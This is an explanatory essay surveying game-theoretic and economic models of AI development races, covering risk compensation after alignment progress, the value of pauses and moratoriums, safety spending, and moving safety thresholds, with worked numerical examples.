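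| Difficulty *k* | Risk with *w* = 0, no limit | Risk with *w* = 0, speed limit 0.6 | Risk with *w* = 0.5, no limit | Risk with *w* = 0.5, speed limit 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 30% | 38% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 15% | 44% | 15% |

With nothing to lose and a speed limit of 0.6, lowering *k* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 50 to 30 percent, because the developer would like to go at speed 1 but can't exceed the limit. In the last column, the risk rises and then falls. *Notes on risk compensation* predicts that this pattern will be typical and gives aviation as an example. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and there would be fewer crashes in total. Once flying was safe enough for wide use, further improvements greatly reduced crashes per flight, because passengers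 would gain very little from reckless flying.

Safety measures can change how severe a disaster is as well as how likely it is. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper, compares them to chalk that helps a doomed rock climber get higher before she falls. If an AI is certain to fail at some point, and failure is worse the more powerful the AI is, then a measure that postpones the first failure does harm. The argument does not apply if the measure gives the AI a good chance of never failing catastrophically.

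### What competition adds

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe studied risk compensation among rivals in their safety-performance tradeoff model (2022). Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces an interactive version. In the model, a curve gives the best performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. A breakthrough in alignment shifts the curve, so a system with the same performance is safer than before. But competition gives companies a reason to move along the new curve to riskier systems that perform better.

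In a simple race, developers can speed up enough to cancel the whole benefit of easier alignment. Suppose two developers compete for a fixed prize, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of their combined speed. The loser gets nothing, and the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability *kv*, where *v* is the winner's speed and *k* is lower when alignment is easier. In equilibrium, both choose a speed of 1/(3*k*), so the risk is one third whatever *k* is. Halving *k* doubles both speeds, and each developer still has an even chance at the same prize. A developer with no rival would go as slowly as possible, so all of the risk comes from the race.

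Modeling Cooperation reports that competition can completely erode the benefit of a safety breakthrough, but that total risk rises only in an edge case, which requires the safety improvement to extend to every level of performance and a particular formula to decide who wins. The group considers this case highly unlikely in practice. If companies are already at a performance boundary, where any further performance is prohibitively expensive, safety progress always reduces the risk. Careless companies are more likely to be at that boundary, so alignment research may help most with the least careful developers, while small advances encourage more careful ones to take extra risks.

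The boundary also explains the result in *Racing to the Precipice*. In that model, a team that takes no precautions already performs at its full capability, so making safety easier improves only the performance of careful teams and reduces the advantage of carelessness. In the small race above, by contrast, a lower *k* raises the speed available at every level of risk, and raises it most at the highest levels.

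The effect of alignment research on a race therefore depends partly on which systems it improves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends improving the performance of safe designs, such as agents that explain their reasoning in a form people can read, since explaining may slow them down. Such progress is closer to making safety slow a team less in *Racing to the Precipice* than to lowering *k*.

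### When a safer technology tempts rivals to deploy it

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled two states racing to deploy a military technology. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up in every period. It can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The most capable version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk. Winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and a disaster −1, so *e* measures enmity, as in *Racing to the Precipice*.

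Safety progress here means lowering the risk of the strongest version while the weaker version's risk stays fixed at 5 percent per deployment. The next table shows the chance that a race between two states tied at level 2 ends in disaster, calculated from the parameter values in the draft's charts. Where the model has several equilibria, the figures are for the safest one, as in the draft.

| Risk each time a state deploys the strongest version | Overall risk, *e* = 0.3 | Overall risk, *e* = 0.6 |
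|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9% | 9% |
| 25% | 9% | 26% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 8% | 8% | 8% |

At the lower enmity, reducing the strongest version's risk from 25 to 15 percent raises the overall risk from 9 to 16 percent, because both states switch to that version. At the higher enmity, both states already use it when its risk is 25 percent, so the same progress lowers the overall risk from 26 to 16 percent. Safety progress raises the overall risk only where it makes a state stop holding back, and states that dislike each other more hold back less to begin with.

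Stafford and colleagues prove that this reversal occurs between tied states if the weaker version is moderately effective and carries little risk. In numerical tests, they found the same pattern when one state is ahead. It also persisted with more than two states and without a completely safe final level. The jump is so sudden partly because the states have only a few versions to choose from. The assumption that research improves only the strongest version also matters, because holding back would become more attractive if the weaker one became safer too. The draft therefore suggests that researchers should sometimes work on the safety of less powerful systems, or delay sharing partial results until they can reduce the danger substantially.

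### If developers must pay for speed

Developers in these models can go faster without spending more. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), developers instead buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Using *X*<sub>p</sub> on performance produces *p* = *BX*<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>, and using *X*<sub>s</sub> on safety produces *s* = *AX*<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup>*p*<sup>−θ</sup>. Safety is measured as the odds of avoiding a disaster, so *s* = 4 means an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. *A* is the productivity of safety work, and θ, the safety tax, determines how quickly safety falls as performance rises.

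For identical developers, cheaper computing power raises the risk only if the safety tax θ is greater than α/β, because extra performance then adds danger faster than extra safety spending removes it. Suppose α and β are both 1/2 and each developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance. The odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by 2<sup>α−θβ</sup>. At θ = 2, odds of 4 to 1 fall to about 2.8 to 1, so the risk of disaster rises from 20 to 26 percent. At θ = 1/2, the risk falls from 20 to 17 percent.

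This result is about the price of computing power, but the same equations also cover the case where *A* rises because safety work has become more productive. If only the winner can cause a disaster and safety spending has diminishing returns, the risk falls for two identical developers, even though both also spend more on performance. Risk compensation is only partial here because extra performance costs money and the prize doesn't grow.

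A mistaken belief that alignment is easy is more dangerous. In the single-developer case, suppose an apparent breakthrough leads the developer to believe wrongly that *k* has halved. The developer doubles its speed, which raises the risk from 50 to 100 percent. Jensen and colleagues consider rivals who disagree about *A*, and ask which of them a third party should help with cheaper computing power. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the disagreement is large enough, it is better to help the rival who expects safety to be hard. If the disagreement is small, that help can backfire, because the other rival cuts its precautions to keep up. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims numerically for many parameter values but did not prove them.

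### How much a small lead matters

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, so the team with the higher score does not always win. A parameter *m*, called decisiveness, determines how much a small lead improves a team's chance of winning. For two teams that know they are equally capable, with enmity at 1, the equilibrium safety level is 2/*m*, up to a maximum of 1. The risk is zero at *m* = 2, 50 percent at *m* = 4 and 75 percent at *m* = 8.

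Halving the performance lost to safety would have the same effect for these two teams as halving *m*. At *m* = 8, the risk would fall from 75 to 50 percent. Easier alignment reduces the risk here because a careless team still can't exceed its full capability.

Decisiveness also changes Armstrong and colleagues' result about public capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publishing every team's capabilities is safer than having each team know only its own, except in very decisive races. In their main example, publishing stops being safer at *m* = 6. When capabilities are public, a weak team can learn that it is too far behind to compete. Luck also makes a race between closely matched teams less dangerous, because cutting precautions no longer guarantees victory.

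The same authors expect decisiveness to be high when developers know clearly what it takes to succeed. Alignment research that also showed how to build more powerful AI could therefore raise the risk by making the race more decisive. Their historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results openly. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and the United States later went ahead with the first test despite an earlier fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. But the country had entered the war in the meantime, so the case doesn't show how much of the change was due to decisiveness.

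### What would prevent the offset

A shortage of computing power or electricity could act as the speed limit in the first table, but the protection lasts only as long as the limit holds. Modeling Cooperation notes that its model ignores the possibility that safety research helps developers push the performance boundary outwards.

A legal limit on speed or capability works in the same way if it is binding, but a limit on risk does not. If a regulator allows a 20 percent chance of disaster, the developer in the first example goes at a speed of 0.2/*k*, so halving *k* doubles the speed and leaves the risk at 20 percent. That is still much better than 50 percent, but the research makes the public no safer. Between countries, there may be no regulator able to enforce either rule. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a self-enforcing pact in which the country that is behind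 gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, this works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large.

Some safety gains are also hard to trade for speed. Suppose *k* = 1 and a flaw adds 20 percentage points of risk at any speed. The developer's best speed is 0.4, and the total risk is 60 percent. Fixing the flaw would lower the risk to 40 percent at the same speed. But the developer speeds up to 0.5, so the risk falls only to 50 percent, half of the possible reduction. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* draws a related distinction, arguing that companies' responses can undo safety work with commercial value much more than work aimed specifically at existential risk.

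Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that developers don't necessarily choose precautions by weighing the safety gained against what they give up. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* objected that AI companies had little restraint to relax. But according to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of several leading AI companies in September 2026 supported pacing the frontier. If companies do slow down because of the danger, an alignment breakthrough could persuade them to speed up again, although Fudenberg and Koh's own model implies that faster safety progress makes mutual restraint easier.

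### Evidence from cars and motor racing

The best-known evidence comes from driving. As *Notes on risk compensation* recounts, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies found little or no such effect. The evidence is apparently stronger in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, where going slightly faster can greatly improve a driver's chance of winning. Modeling Cooperation says compensation reduces but doesn't eliminate the benefit of seatbelts and bicycle helmets, and expects competition to make the problem worse for AI.

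Motor racing is the closer comparison because AI developers also compete for position. But drivers see many crashes and can learn how safe their cars have become, while AI developers would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Their reaction to easier alignment would therefore depend on how safe they believe their systems are. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that training on human feedback, which makes models more reliable, may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones, but it does not measure this effect. Risk compensation can also take years to appear, so an initial fall in accidents does not show how much of the benefit will last.

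Fernández Domingos and Han found that participants in their race experiment responded weakly to risk. If developers respond as weakly to a fall in risk, they will not speed up enough to cancel the whole benefit of safer technology, so the finding gives some reason to doubt that they would. However, the experiment did not make the technology safer during a race.

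## What happens when catastrophe has a fixed probability?

In models that give catastrophe a fixed probability, building advanced AI is a gamble. The players decide whether to gamble, and sometimes how much, but they cannot learn to make the gamble safer.

### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who can switch on an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. If *g* is the growth rate and δ is the hazard rate, running the AI for *T* years multiplies consumption by e<sup>*gT*</sup>, and humanity survives with probability e<sup>−δ*T*</sup>. The planner chooses *T* once, to maximize expected wellbeing.

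One more year of AI raises consumption by the fraction *g* but kills everyone with probability δ. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The extra year is worth the risk as long as δ*v* is less than *g*, so the planner stops when *v* reaches *g*/δ, which is 10 here. In the United States *v* is about 6, because a year of life is valued at around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less relative to staying alive, so *v* rises.

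How fast *v* rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, without limit. Consumption must then grow 55-fold before *v* reaches 10, which takes 40 years and brings the total risk of extinction to 33 percent. At γ = 2, wellbeing has an upper limit. The planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 percent higher and the total risk is 4 percent. At γ = 3, the total risk is 2 percent.

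If the AI is twice as dangerous, with δ at 2 percent, *g*/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the planner never switches the AI on. If the AI is half as dangerous, with δ at 0.5 percent, the planner with γ = 1 runs it for 140 years and accepts a total risk of 50 percent. This is risk compensation by a developer with no rivals. As δ approaches zero, the accepted risk approaches 63 percent, the same figure as in *Notes on risk compensation*. At γ = 2, halving δ raises the accepted risk only from 4 to 5 percent.

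These results also depend on whose preferences count. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. People in poor countries might also accept more risk than people in rich ones, because extra income is worth more to them.

### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second version of the model, the planner either adopts AI permanently or never does, and all the risk comes at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction the planner would accept.

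| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When wellbeing has an upper limit, even infinite consumption justifies little extra risk, because people are already fairly close to the limit. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, justifies much more risk, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does.

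Most of the jump follows from arithmetic. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year plus the death rate. With a death rate of 1 percent, a constant level of wellbeing that lasts forever is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of it today. Cutting the death rate to 0.5 percent raises that to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. That gain is worth a 25 percent risk of losing everything, even if AI adds nothing to consumption.

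Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In the case with infinite consumption and γ = 3, it lowers the acceptable risk from 2.6 to 0.9 percent if AI has no effect on health, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 27 to 91 percent, because all later generations live longer too.

The 91 percent figure assumes that Jones's planner must adopt this AI now or give it up forever. It doesn't measure how much risk is worth taking to avoid a delay, because if people could adopt a safer version 20 years later, nearly all of those later generations would still get the longer lives. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people consider extinction worse, and counting it as worse would lower every number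 in the table.

### Paying for better odds

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), spending on safety reduces the probability of catastrophe. In the baseline, AI arrives in ten years and brings a one-time extinction risk of 1 percent if nobody spends anything on safety. Spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending the equivalent of one year's GDP halves the removable part, and spending the same again halves what is left of that part.

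The best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. The amount is large because American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per head, even if future generations count for nothing. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in nearly all the others. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

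Harder alignment can justify either more or less spending in this model. The next table varies the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. Its first row follows from Jones's condition for when spending nothing is best.

| Share of removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP | Best yearly spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% of GDP | 1% |
| 20% | 7.2% of GDP | 0.93% |
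| 50% | 15.8% of GDP | 0.67% |
| 80% | 12.5% of GDP | 0.57% |

The money is better spent on something else if safety work is very ineffective, and a smaller amount is enough if it is very effective. Jones has no data on which row is closest to the truth, so the model supports a large safety budget only for someone who already believes that spending can substantially reduce risk.

### Why waiting does not help

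In the spending model, a later arrival of AI is safer only because it leaves more years in which to spend. The best plan leaves a catastrophe risk of 0.78 percent if AI arrives in five years and 0.62 percent if it arrives in 20. If nobody spends anything, the risk is 1 percent no matter when AI arrives.

When the probability of catastrophe is fixed, delay cannot make AI safer. Suppose that life without AI is worth 50, and that life with AI is worth 60 but adopting it carries a 10 percent risk of extinction. Adopting it now is worth 54. Waiting until discounting has halved the value of everything that follows is worth half of 50 plus half of 54, or 52. If the risk is 30 percent, adopting AI now is worth 42, never adopting it is worth 50, and waiting is worth 46. As long as nothing else changes in the meantime, the value of waiting always falls between the values of adopting now and never adopting,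 so waiting can't be better than both. Using such a model to argue against a pause is therefore circular, because the model already assumes that a pause can't reduce the risk.

Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most cases, the pause did more harm than good because it delayed the benefits of growth. It helped only when extra consumption kept its value relatively well and either the pause achieved the larger reduction or the future was given more weight. Houlden assumed the size of the reduction, so the exercise shows how much safety progress would justify a pause but doesn't predict how much a pause would bring.

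Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI while safety work can still lower the risk. Calculations with a fixed probability of catastrophe would apply once the risk can't be lowered any further.

### When would rivals agree to stop?

A race can lead to far more risk than a planner would accept. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, applies Jones's hazard to a race between two teams. With γ = 1, a planner would use AI for the equivalent of 40 years, with a 33 percent risk of extinction. In one example, a team with a small lead uses it for the equivalent of 139 years, with a 75 percent risk, because the other team is willing to risk overtaking until everyone is rich enough.

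In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two countries would choose a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every economically relevant area. Each country either pauses or races. The winner's AI is completely safe if that country paused. If it raced, its AI has a safety level *s* of 0.85, so there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that harms both countries equally.

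The 15 percent is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those answers are about how AI will turn out overall, but the game requires an estimate of the risk that racing adds compared with pausing.

A safe victory is worth 1 to a country, a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe costs *C*. *W*, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. When *W* = 1, the loser gets nothing. If both countries make the same choice, the one with a capability lead of Δ wins with probability

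*P* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−Δ/σ</sup>),

where σ stands for technological uncertainty. The larger σ is, the less a lead matters. Racing against a country that pauses adds 1 − *s*, or 0.15, to the racing country's lead.

Take two equally capable countries with *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 and *C* = 3. If only Country 1 races, it has an effective lead of 0.15 and wins with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−1.5</sup>), or 82 percent. Winning is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3, which is 0.40, and losing is worth 0, so its expected payoff is 0.33. Country 2 has an 18 percent chance of a safe victory worth 1 and an 82 percent chance of a defeat worth −0.45, because Country 1's AI might cause a catastrophe. Its expected payoff is −0.19. The full table, with Country 1's payoff first, is:

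| | Country 2 pauses | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.19, 0.33 |
| **Country 1 races** | 0.33, −0.19 | −0.03, −0.03 |

This is a stag hunt, with a mutual pause and a mutual race both equilibria. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust.

With the other values unchanged, this situation holds when *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9. If *C* is lower, each country races whatever the other does. Each pauses when *C* is higher, even if the other races, so self-interest alone produces a moratorium. The upper threshold is high because joining a race already under way raises the probability of catastrophe only from 12 to 15 percent.

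A moratorium becomes easier if *W* is lowered to 0.7, which reduces the two thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9, or if σ is raised to 0.2, which reduces them to 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their equations one of the two countries always wins, so σ represents luck, as low decisiveness does in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

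A country with a clear lead of 0.2 pauses once *C* exceeds about 1.4, even if its rival races. The country behind keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6, because its rival's caution gives it a chance to catch up. Above that level, both pause without needing to trust each other.

Harder alignment can work both for and against a moratorium. Suppose it doubles the risk from racing to 30 percent. In this game the racing country's speed advantage doubles too, because 1 − *s* represents both. For equally capable countries, the lower threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.6, so a mutual pause is easier to maintain. The upper threshold rises from 8.9 to 21, so it is harder to pause while the other country races. If the risk doubled but the speed advantage did not, the thresholds would fall to 0.3 and 3.1. The effect of harder alignment therefore depends on whether it also increases the speed advantage from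 racing.

The game assumes that a country that pauses gets a perfectly safe AI. It doesn't represent research or how long the pause lasts, so it doesn't explain why pausing makes AI safe. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and they cite open letters, polls and new government safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but not how governments weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about the paper from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, they write that the major powers still appear to expect more benefit than harm from racing.

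### Does racing change the odds?

The main objection to a fixed probability is that racing leaves less time for alignment research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suppose that a race doubles the speed of development. Developers would then replace each generation of AI twice as quickly, so researchers would have half as long to use it for safety work before a stronger one arrives. Competition also draws people and AI systems away from safety and towards capabilities. Both effects reduce the safety progress made before AI reaches each new level of capability.

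Racing can also make existing safety research less useful by making it harder for a developer to stop. Tests for dangerous abilities or hidden goals help only if the developer can stop when the results are bad, a point that the two philosophers take from Joe Carlsmith's model of a "safety range".

Supporters of racing can answer that slowing AI would also slow alignment research, because stronger systems are more realistic to study and can do some of the research themselves. That weakens the objection to treating the probability of catastrophe as fixed, but the probability is fixed only if safety progress depends on capability alone and not on time.

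Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make their case with a payoff table that they revise in three steps. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Only one races (racer, other) | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Winning may not bring lasting dominance | 3, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
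| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5, 5 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game starts as a prisoner's dilemma and ends as a stag hunt. The change comes from doubts about the prize and from the benefits of cooperation. After the step that concerns alignment, from the first row to the second, each country still gains by racing, whatever the other does.

The table may understate the force of the argument about research time. A country that races alone also leaves less time for safety work, yet its payoff stays at 4 in the second row. If the extra danger lowered that payoff below 3, mutual restraint would already be an equilibrium, even if the winner gained lasting dominance.

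### Can a careful leader lower the risk by winning?

A developer might accept that racing is dangerous and still believe the world is safer if it wins. Jones, quoted by Gilson, describes an AI lab reasoning that it should take part because it can't stop the others and "maybe I'm safer than the other people".

If each developer's probability of causing a catastrophe is fixed, a careful developer can reduce the risk by joining the race. Suppose a careful developer's AI would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless developer's AI a 30 percent chance. If the careful developer stays out, the risk is 30 percent. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, the risk is 20 percent. But if the competition takes enough time from safety work to raise both probabilities by 10 percentage points, the risk is 30 percent, the same as if the careful developer had stayed out. Any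 larger increase makes joining harmful. A developer may also be wrong to think it is the careful one, since its competitors can believe the same about themselves.

The argument is stronger for a developer that has a lead and is willing to use it for safety. In the moratorium game, a country that is ahead by 0.2 and takes every precaution still beats a racing rival 62 percent of the time. The risk of catastrophe is then about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race. The country lowers the risk by giving up speed, which is the opposite of what most advocates of racing recommend.

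Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic and argue that a country that races makes its rivals more likely to race too. In 2025 they did not think a full race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and many leading models were free to download. If a rival's decision depends on the careful country's, the careful country must also count the risk of starting a race that would not otherwise have happened.

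## What happens when safety is a milestone or a moving threshold?

In models where safety is a milestone that researchers have to reach, waiting can reduce the risk by giving them more time. These models differ in whether one solution is enough or researchers have to keep up with ever stronger AI.

### A race between two dates

The simplest version compares the date when researchers solve alignment with the date when somebody builds powerful AI. If the solution comes first, the AI is safe; otherwise there is a catastrophe. Suppose researchers take ten years on average to find the solution and are equally likely to find it in any month until they do. The time required then has an exponential distribution, and the probability of having the solution within *t* years is 1 − e<sup>−*t*/10</sup>. If powerful AI is five years away, the chance of being ready is 39 percent. Two more years raise it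 to 50 percent.

The value of those two years depends on how hard alignment is.

| Average time to solve alignment | Ready in 5 years | Ready in 7 years | Gain from two more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 92% | 97% | 5 points |
| 10 years | 39% | 50% | 11 points |
| 40 years | 12% | 16% | 4 points |

A delay helps most when alignment is moderately hard. If researchers need two years on average, they will probably be ready without the delay, and if they need 40, they probably won't be ready even with it.

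The exponential distribution also rules out partial progress. After ten years without success, researchers can still expect to need another ten. Suppose instead that alignment takes ten steps, one after another, and each takes a year on average. The average total is still ten years, but the chance of finishing within five years falls from 39 to 3 percent. The chance of finishing within seven years is 17 percent. So two people who both expect alignment to take about ten years can have very different views of the danger.

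Nobody in this model makes decisions. A developer that could recognise the solution and was free to wait for it would face no risk, so all the danger comes from developers that can't or won't wait.

### How much safety does each level of capability need?

A single date for solving alignment makes sense only if the solution also works for every later system. A safety tax function doesn't need that assumption, because the level of safety *S* that a technology needs can vary with its capability *C*. In a once-and-done problem, *S* stops rising at some point. Error-correcting codes, for example, let engineers send clear signals over noisy lines with little extra effort, however much the lines improve. In an ongoing problem, *S* keeps rising with *C*, as in computer security, where new kinds of system can be attacked in new ways.

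Many real problems are partly once-and-done and partly ongoing, and one formula can represent both types and their mixtures. Let *S* and *C* be the total safety and capability work done, in researcher-years for example, so that the safety tax is *S*/*C*. As an illustration, suppose that *S* = *F* + *hC* once capability work has reached 100 researcher-years. *F* is a fixed amount of safety work, and *h* is the additional safety work needed for each further researcher-year of capability work. The problem is once-and-done if *h* is zero and ongoing if *F* is zero.

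| Capability work so far | Once-and-done (*F* = 100) | Ongoing (*h* = 10%) | Mixed (*F* = 100, *h* = 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 (tax of 100%) | 10 (10%) | 102 (102%) |
| 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) | 120 (12%) |
| 10,000 | 100 (1%) | 1,000 (10%) | 300 (3%) |

In the mixed case, rivals who could agree to spend 12 percent as much on safety as on capability would cope with the later stages but not with the first. A technology too weak to do harm needs almost no safety work, so the tax usually rises to a peak before it falls. Competitors struggle to meet a high peak, especially if it comes suddenly. For AI, the peak could come with systems moderately more capable than people, if weaker systems can't do lasting damage and researchers have worked out general methods by the time much stronger systems arrive.

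The same function determines the safety threshold. Solving a once-and-done problem removes the threshold. In an ongoing problem with a constant tax, steady safety work raises the threshold at a steady rate.

### Staying within the safety range

Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, applies the idea of a threshold to each developer separately. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed, and its safety range extends to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. To stay safe, the developer has to keep its frontier within its range. Safety research extends the range, but the developer must also be able to tell where the range ends and hold back when the next system would fall outside it.

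Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely and a weak flashlight for finding it, and they must be willing to stand still until the way is clear. Mathematical models of a threshold tend to leave out the flashlight, because they assume developers know exactly where the danger begins. A real developer could overestimate its safety range and go beyond it while believing it was being careful.

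When there are several developers, one that goes beyond its safety range can endanger the rest. Developers can also help each other by publishing safety research, which extends everyone's range. Carlsmith treats the difficulty of alignment as a fact about the technology that nobody can change, and separates it from how competently people respond. People can improve their response without finding a method that would work no matter how hard alignment turned out to be. Carlsmith acknowledges that this picture is highly simplified, since real capability has many dimensions and safety is a matter of probability.

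### Two firms and a moving threshold

Fudenberg and Koh build the threshold into a game between two firms. Each firm chooses a development speed between 0, a pause, and 1, full speed. Its capability *A* is the sum of its past speeds, so one unit is a year's development at full speed. The threshold rises at a constant rate *g*, between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

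Until then, firm *i* with rival *j* earns profit at the rate

exp(α*A*<sub>*i*</sub> − β*A*<sub>*j*</sub>),

where α is greater than β. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's, but if both advance equally, both earn more. Development itself costs nothing, so a firm's only reason to slow down is the danger.

Suppose the hazard rate above the threshold is a constant λ, and both firms start exactly at the threshold with capability 0. If both race, each has capability *t* after *t* years and earns e<sup>(α−β)*t*</sup>, provided there has been no disaster. With future profits discounted at a rate *r*, the race is worth

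1/(*r* + λ − (α − β))

to each firm. If both pace themselves at speed *g*, they stay on the threshold and face no danger. Their profits grow more slowly, and pacing is worth

1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)).

Pacing is at least as good as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The left side is the hazard that the firms avoid by pacing, and the right side is the profit growth that they give up.

For example, let α be 10 percent a year, β 4 percent, *r* 20 percent and *g* one half. Pacing is then better if the hazard is at least 3 percent a year. At a hazard of 4 percent, pacing is worth 5.9 years of current profit to each firm and racing is worth 5.6. At 2 percent, racing is worth 6.3.

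### When will the firms hold back?

The calculation above compares two things the firms could do together, but it doesn't show whether either is an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh focus on equilibria in which a firm's speed depends only on the two capabilities and the threshold, and they find three regions.

| Hazard above the threshold | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 3% a year | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not |
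| Between the two cutoffs | 3% to 5% | Both are equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 5% | Pacing is an equilibrium, and permanent racing is not |

The lower cutoff is the same as the condition for pacing to be better, because a firm that breaks away and races alone moves the frontier as fast as two racing firms would. It therefore faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much. So if a joint race is worth more than pacing, either firm can get at least that much by breaking away.

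The upper cutoff is higher because a leader that slows down while its rival always races gives up growth, and the rival keeps reducing its profits. Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens will race too. The threat of a permanent race after any breach can support pacing between the cutoffs but not below the lower one. In the example, no such threat can keep the firms from racing at a hazard of 2 percent.

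An equilibrium with pacing does not guarantee safety from every starting point. If the firms are already above the threshold, their existing systems remain dangerous during a pause, and the firms give up growth while they wait. With a hazard of 4 percent in the example, two equally capable firms pause if safety will catch up within about ten and a half months. If it will take longer, they race forever. At 6 percent, they will wait up to 26 months. Pacing is therefore easier to achieve before the frontier has moved far beyond the threshold. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing in September 2026, the stated aim was to let safety research and institutions catch up, which suggests that the frontier was already above the threshold.

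Harder alignment can make restraint more or less likely. If it makes the threshold rise more slowly, both cutoffs go up. Reducing *g* from 0.5 to 0.2 raises them to 4.8 and 8 percent, so a hazard of 4 percent is no longer high enough to sustain pacing. If harder alignment instead means a higher hazard for firms above the threshold, restraint becomes easier. Firms that race at a hazard of 2 percent face an 18 percent chance of disaster over ten years, while firms that stay on the threshold because the hazard is 6 percent face none. The firms in the model care only about their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the harm to everyone else.

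### Why faster safety progress may not end the race

With a constant hazard, both cutoffs approach zero as *g* approaches 1, so even a small hazard rules out permanent racing if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

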